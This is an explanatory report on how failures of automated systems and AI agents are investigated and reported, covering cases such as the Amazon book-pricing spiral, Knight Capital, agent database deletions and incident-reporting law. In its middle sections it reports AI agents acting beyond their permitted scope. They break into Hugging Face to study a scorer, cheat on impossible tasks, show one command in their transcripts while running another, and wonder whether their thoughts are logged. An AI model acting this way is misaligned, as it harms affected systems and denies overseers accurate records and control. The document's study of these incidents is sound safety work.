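The coding was fairly consistent. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Correcting for chance matters for rare modes. Only 6% of the incidents involved a failed attempt to stop the agent, so two coders who each picked 6% at random would still agree about 89% of the time. Kappa for that mode was 0.91, which means the two researchers agreed about 99% of the time. Kappa was lowest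 for behaviour that drifts, at 0.74, and was 0.95 for autonomy. But the same two researchers had helped write the definitions, and coders who hadn't might agree less.

Wang and colleagues use the newsroom shop as their example of drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its goal. Stern's account only partly fits that description, because a false rule and a forged document each changed the prices abruptly.

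Wang and colleagues also argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as its model. The PocketOS case supports this, because the same agent could not have deleted the database if its key had carried narrower permissions. But we can't tell from a collection of news reports how much the setup matters. Measuring that would take an experiment that runs the same model on the same task under different setups, which they recommend.

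### Repeated attempts, and many agents at once

An agent that fails at a task often tries again, and each attempt is another chance to do something nobody authorised. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, turns this into a formula. On each attempt, the agent may finish the task (with probability s), stop safely or ask for help (g), or cause an effect outside its permitted scope (e). Otherwise it tries again. If the probabilities stay constant and h is their sum, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts is

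(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

The probability e is itself the product of two others: the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. Suppose an agent tries something out of scope on 2% of attempts and half of those succeed, so e is 1%. Suppose also that s is 5% and g is 4%. The first row below shows the result, and the others change one thing at a time:

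| Situation | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task can be done | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| The task is impossible | 8.0% | 20% | 20% |
| The task is impossible and the agent never stops | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| The same, but only 5% of out-of-scope tries succeed | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100% |

Restricting an agent's access makes trouble much less likely within a fixed number of attempts. But if the agent can neither succeed nor stop, the chance of trouble rises toward certainty unless its attempts are limited. In practice, the chance per attempt will not stay constant, since an agent may try different things after each failure.

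Giving the agent a way to stop seems to help. Bouke cites a test in which the only way to pass was to cheat. Letting the agent abandon the task and refer it to a person reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

Bouke also reviewed 22 incidents published from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of them the agent carried on instead of stopping, and in six the task could not be completed within the permitted scope. In 20 of the 22, the agent's environment did not block the out-of-scope action. This last figure is weak evidence of how often boundaries hold, because blocked attempts seldom become published incidents.

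Running more agents also raises the risk. If each agent has a 6.5% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect and they act independently, the chance that at least one of 20 causes one is about 74%. Agents that share what they find do not act independently. In July 2026, many agents that OpenAI was testing acted together outside their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bouke suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that sharing might work like giving every agent more attempts.

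### The agents under the four descriptors

| Descriptor | The Claude-run shops, 2025 | Replit, Kiro and Cursor, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lay | The goal and authority given; also one component, a model too ready to agree | The authority given; in Replit's case also one component, an agent that did not follow the freeze |
| Degree of human agency | Somebody could have foreseen it; in the newsroom, customers aimed for free goods and Anthropic expected them to try | Somebody could have foreseen it |
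| When introduced and when shown | Introduced when each shop opened; shown within weeks, and in the newsroom within days | Introduced when each agent got its access; shown in July 2025, December 2025 and by April 2026 |
| How preventable | Zero prices: trivially, by a minimum at the checkout. Poor buying and pricing: with some difficulty | The deletions: trivially to with some difficulty, by whoever granted the access |

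It is harder to blame a failure on one component when the system is an agent than it was with Knight's router. The router was defective because it sent orders that nobody had placed, and engineers could point to the code responsible. The office agent was helping whoever talked to it, which is roughly what its makers had trained it to do. The same model might have answered customers' questions very well in a shop where somebody else set the prices.

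## How such failures are investigated, and who has to report them

Knight Capital's staff suspected the new code and removed it while the router was still trading, before they knew what each server was doing. This made matters worse. To reduce the risk of acting on a mistaken suspicion, investigators first establish the sequence of events from records, then propose a mechanism that would have produced it and test that mechanism by prediction or replay. Finally, they ask what would have prevented the outcome and why the organisation had not already done it.

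Stopping the harm can't wait for any of this, but people can often stop a system without knowing what is wrong with it.

### How Eisen tested his explanation

Michael Eisen had access only to a public web page, not to either bookseller's program. He reloaded the page until he knew the order and size of the price changes.

He inferred the mechanism from the ratio between the two prices. On the first day, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times profnath's. A single ratio proves nothing by itself, but by the end of the next day both prices had changed and the ratio had not, which was evidence that the prices were linked.

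The pattern then held for a week, but the ratios would also have stayed the same if each program had ignored the other and raised its own price by 26.8% a day. On 19 April, profnath's price fell to $106.23. The next price from bordeebook was $134.97, which is 1.270589 times profnath's new price, as Eisen's explanation predicted. With fixed daily increases, it would have been about $30 million.

That test covers only bordeebook's rule. The evidence that profnath was following bordeebook is weaker, because a seller who raised its price by exactly 26.8429% every day would have produced the same figures. Eisen's explanation is much more believable, since sellers often undercut a rival slightly and hardly anyone would choose that exact daily rise. But this judgment is based on what sellers usually do, and no observation ruled out the other explanation.

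A replay means running the system again with the same inputs. Nobody could do this with the booksellers' programs, though anyone can redo the arithmetic. Having the software doesn't guarantee a proper test, as Informed Repricer's two mistaken patches in 2018 showed.

### Accidents as failures of control

Investigators often look for a root cause by tracing events backwards. The book's price passed $1 million because profnath's program had no effective maximum. Nobody had set one, perhaps because the software didn't require it, and Amazon listed the price anyway. Any of these could be called the root cause, depending on where investigators stop, and people tend to stop at something they can fix or somebody they can blame.

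Nancy Leveson proposed an alternative in 2004 called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as "never buy more shares than the customer ordered", and on controllers that enforce them. A controller can be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. It has some means of acting, receives feedback, and works from a model, possibly wrong, of what it controls. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, which can occur without any part breaking. A controller may give a harmful command, fail to give a necessary one, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late.

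CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is her method for investigating accidents on this basis. Her *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides the work into five parts:

1. Collect the basic facts and identify the constraint that failed.
2. Draw the controllers and the connections between them.
3. Ask of each controller why its actions made sense to it at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change.
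5. Recommend improvements.

The third part is a guard against hindsight, because it makes the investigator reconstruct what people knew before the accident.

For the book, the constraint might be that an asking price must stay within reach of some conceivable buyer. At least three kinds of controller could have enforced it:

| Controller | What it could do | What it could see | Why control was inadequate |
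|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller | Set a multiplier and a maximum | Both prices, but not the other seller's rule | It presumably assumed that the rival's price reflected what the book was worth |
| A repricing service, if either seller used one | Require a maximum, or send an alert | Its customer's rule; both rules, if both sellers were customers | It let a rule run with no effective limit |
| Amazon, as the marketplace | Refuse or question a price | Every price, including the used copies | It listed the book at $23.7 million |

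Amazon could not see either seller's pricing rule, but it could see from the prices alone that a new copy cost tens of thousands of times as much as a used one. If both sellers used the same repricing service, that service could have multiplied their two pricing factors and predicted the spiral before the first price change. Nobody has established whether they shared one, so investigators doing a real CAST analysis would have to find out before recommending any changes to it.

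The control diagram suggests several remedies, including a check at the marketplace, which would still work if the repricer was faulty. A search for one root cause would probably have led to only one, a maximum price.

CAST can produce a long list of weaknesses without ranking them, and the investigator still has to decide whether to stop at Amazon or go as far up as competition law. Leveson wants to know why an accident happened, not who was to blame, but courts and insurers have to decide who pays. A full analysis of the book's pricing would also have cost far more than the lost sale. CAST is worth using when repairing one part would leave the same kind of accident possible elsewhere. At Knight, for example, installing the correct code on the eighth server would still have left the firm with no limit on the next faulty program.

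### Who investigates

How far an investigation gets depends largely on who carries it out:

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the SEC at Knight | Internal records and staff | Independent of the company, though it may be judging rules it wrote or enforced | Strong, usually with penalties |
| Public inquiry, such as the Robodebt Royal Commission | Government documents and witnesses | Independent, but the government sets its terms | Strong, but others must impose any punishment |
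| Firm hired by the company, such as Quinn Emanuel at Cruise | Potentially everything the company has | The company pays for it | None over outsiders |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR at OpenAI | Whatever the company agrees to share | Depends on the terms | None |
| Journalist or private observer, such as Eisen | Public information and willing sources | Usually high | None |
| Incident database | Published reports | Usually high | None |

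Investigations that use legal powers tend to publish their findings late. The SEC issued its order on Knight more than a year after the failure, and the Royal Commission reported nearly four years after Robodebt ended. Eisen published within days, but only because the evidence was on a public page. No outsider could have worked out from share prices that Knight had reused a flag, and the market data company Nanex gave a wrong explanation when it tried to identify the cause.

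An investigator's power to punish can also make it harder to find out what happened. A company that expects a penalty has its lawyers vet what it says, and a settlement may leave the findings untested in court, as Knight's did. The National Transportation Safety Board avoids part of this problem because it investigates accidents but doesn't regulate.

Incident databases come last in the chain of reporting and repeat earlier mistakes, such as the wrong year and the wrong developer in the book's record. Expert annotators don't fully solve this. Pittaras and McGregor often had to mark labels as "potential" even though the annotators were engineers and safety researchers at doctoral level.

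### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, has set out what an outside investigator would need after an AI agent misbehaves. Its proposal followed the attack of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. A month later, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own review of that attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their terms in enough detail to compare them with the proposal:

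| What METR had proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

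The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of the computing credits OpenAI gave them. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators could publish these terms, and they stated that, apart from marked exceptions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning and any attempts at concealment. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies were out of scope. The review therefore covered the early steps of an investigation well but had to leave out most of the later ones, in which investigators ask what would have prevented the attack and why the company had not done it.

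A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for access like the National Transportation Safety Board's, required by law if necessary, but Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI twice extended the original two days so that they could examine better data. This made a real difference because the first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, and such a sample can show how agents attacked but not how many stayed out of it. The last set, of 1,196, included agents that had used the unauthorised message board on which the attack was planned, whether or not they joined in. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered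 the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The Decoder had reported that they wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, but the review found that the agents could already generate the answers and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hugging Face's own analysis of about 17,600 actions could show what the agents did, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that showed why.

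Part of the explanation was that many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted route. If agents cheat because tasks are impossible, unauthorised cooperation should be more common on tasks that no agent solves. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that it was about 47 times as common on those tasks as on solved ones. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because unsolved tasks may differ from solved ones in other ways.

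### What to record about an AI agent

Eisen could explain the Amazon pricing spiral from two prices and the order in which they changed, but an investigator needs far more information to explain what an AI agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. So that investigators can tell these causes apart, the paper recommends that developers and the companies that use agents keep logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system along with access to it, and details of the tools the agent could use.

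The PocketOS deletion shows why the logs alone are not enough. The activity log would contain the command that erased the database, but only information about the tool would show why a key issued for managing web addresses allowed that command. Ezell and colleagues note that public reports generally lack logs and tool information because they can be sensitive. For example, an agent's log may contain a customer's private messages. The researchers therefore distinguish what should go in a report from what a company should keep and give investigators on request.

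Bouke adds that logs should record attempts that a safeguard blocked, as well as those that succeeded. If an agent tried to leave its permitted area 50 times and got out once, a log of successful actions would show the one escape and omit the other 49 attempts. Logs should also show how many attempts the agent was allowed, and whether it finished, stopped safely or ran out of attempts. Of 102 published safety evaluations that Bouke audited, only 20 recorded both rule-breaking and safe stopping, and 79 counted running out of attempts as an ordinary failure.

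An agent may also tamper with the log. During the Hugging Face attack, agents found a way to show one command in their transcripts while running another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out others that were harder to detect. A log is safer if a separate system writes it somewhere the agent has no permission to change.

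Even when records are genuine, there may be too many for investigators to read. A transcript of a million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) is roughly 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read it, and three people working full time would need more than ten years to read 1,300 of them. Many of the real transcripts were longer. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted an agent's view of events uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

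### Why an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than a confession written after a disaster, because an investigator can compare it with what the agent did next. The agents at OpenAI planned their cheating openly in their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren’t necessarily logged?"

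But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. So if an agent writes that it wants to fool a scorer, an investigator has a useful lead, but they can conclude very little if it doesn't.

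A stronger test is to change the suspected cause and run the agents again. If they stopped cooperating when every task was possible, that would be good evidence that the impossible tasks helped cause the cooperation. The investigators at OpenAI could not try this on the main model because they had no way to run it.

### Dividing blame among several agents

When several agents contribute to one accident, the usual automated method is to have a language model read the log and name a single culprit. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that on one benchmark, the best such methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Du and Chen propose assigning each agent a degree of responsibility instead. Their system, also called Audita, is meant for groups of robots and programs directed by language models.

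Each message between agents carries a digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and the effect its author intends. A shared record stores the messages in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, Audita discards the commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of remaining messages, X, that would have averted the accident if they had been different. Sometimes this works only if certain other messages, W, stay as they were. Each message in X gets the grade

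ρ = 1 / (number of messages in X + number of messages in W).

Suppose a worker is injured after two agents each order a robot arm to move, and either order alone would have caused the injury. Changing only one order would not have prevented it, so X contains both orders, W is empty, and each agent gets a grade of ½. If the injury had required both orders, changing either one would have prevented it, and each agent would get 1. The grades are therefore not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

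Audita then reruns the events without the suspected cause to check the result. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty registered in advance. A failure to act, such as a supervisor not sending a required halt, can also count as a cause.

Du and Chen report that Audita cut the error of a standard method about threefold in one set of tests and recovered the planted causes exactly in another, which they built themselves. The guarantees assume that the whole system can be rerun exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Models that run on another company's servers usually can't be rerun exactly, so there the check is only statistical. The agents at OpenAI broke the second assumption by turning a software store into a message board, and agents that can take over servers might break the third. Du and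 Chen intend the result to inform human and legal judgment.

Audita would have missed the cause of the book's price if it had recorded only direct messages, because the two programs read each other's prices from Amazon and never exchanged messages. If Amazon's page had counted as a recorded channel, both sellers' programs would have received a grade of 1, because a large enough change to either rule would have stopped the spiral. Neither program would have been culpable, since each followed its instructions. Audita could have found the owners at fault only if somebody had registered a duty to stop the price at a certain level, and a seller who had thought of that would have set a maximum price.

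### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Most investigations begin only after someone outside the company hears about the failure. But Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that developed it, to report any serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

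The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider may submit an incomplete report first. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which is not in Article 73. That limit matches one in the EU's separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models.

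The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence, but a company in Knight's position would want to change its software within minutes. The rule should not stop anyone from switching a system off, because it covers only alterations made as part of an investigation and requires notice rather than permission.

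It is not entirely clear when the reporting duty takes effect. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the amendment kept the general start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Article 73 is therefore formally in force, but it covers hardly any systems until those dates. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counted incident reporting among the postponed duties before the EU adopted the final text.

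The reporting system is also incomplete. The European Commission's notice *AI Act* (2025), dated 26 September, introduced draft guidance and a reporting form. The final guidance was due by August 2025 but had not appeared when Future of Privacy Forum wrote about the amended timetable. By then, only a few countries had given the Commission a contact point for their authorities.

The Amazon pricing spiral would not have been reportable under the EU AI Act. A lost sale is not serious harm to property, and pricing books is not on the list of high-risk uses. A repricer would also not qualify as a safety component of a regulated product, because the Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes systems used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The two sellers' price multipliers were probably not AI under the Act either,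 though the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as AI are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

That last exclusion matters more for systems like MiDAS. Access to public benefits is on the high-risk list, but MiDAS ran on fixed rules that officials supplied. The guidelines exclude software that only carries out such rules, yet they include early expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that specialists wrote down. A company or agency could argue either way, and would have a reason to claim the exclusion because it would then not have to report.

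If Amazon itself had run a high-risk system as part of its store, the report would have gone to the European Commission's AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gives this office sole supervision of AI systems integrated into very large online platforms, which have included Amazon's store since 2023. Software that an outside bookseller runs on its own account is probably not integrated in that sense.

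### Reporting rules in the United States and at the OECD

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

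Even the Hugging Face attack is a doubtful case under these definitions. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents did try to deceive, but their target was an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue that fooling a scorer is not the same as escaping the company's control. But the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers the largest developers, and gives them 72 hours to report.

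In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has since 2021 required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or shortly afterwards. A June 2025 amendment gives companies five days to report serious crashes. This duty is harder to avoid than the one in Article 73 because the company does not have to decide first whether its software was to blame. Under Article 73, a provider can spend part of its 15 days considering whether there is a causal link. The American rule suits crashes particularly well because they are easy to recognise, whereas there is no equally obvious definition of a wrong benefits decision.

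The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has no power to require reports from companies. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria that governments and database operators can use to describe an incident, so that records from different countries can be compared. The OECD uses "incident" for an event that caused harm and "hazard" for one that could plausibly have caused it.

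| Rule | In force | Time allowed | Would it have covered the book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 15 days; 10 or 2 in some cases | No: not a high-risk use, no serious harm, and probably not AI |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No: no advanced AI model |
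| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No: no advanced AI model |
| US crash reporting | Since 2021, amended in 2025 | 5 days for serious crashes | No: no vehicle |
| OECD framework | Published in 2025; voluntary | None | Perhaps as a hazard, if the programs count as AI |

No law would have required a report about one unsold book, which is reasonable. But if the harm had been serious, it is unclear who would have reported it, because these laws generally place the duty on the company responsible for one system. Profnath and bordeebook could each truthfully have said that their own program worked. Amazon was in the best position to notice the spiral, but as far as anyone knows, it provided neither program.

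The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has called for incident reporting like that already used in aviation and medicine, according to Bouke. Aviation schemes also collect near misses, in which nothing bad happened but easily could have. The book's pricing spiral would have made a good near-miss report because it was harmless, well documented and simple enough for anyone to check. A marketplace would need a threshold to keep such reports manageable, perhaps a new copy listed at more than 1,000 times the price of the cheapest used one. On the first day that Eisen's lab looked, the book's price was already nearly fifty times that threshold.
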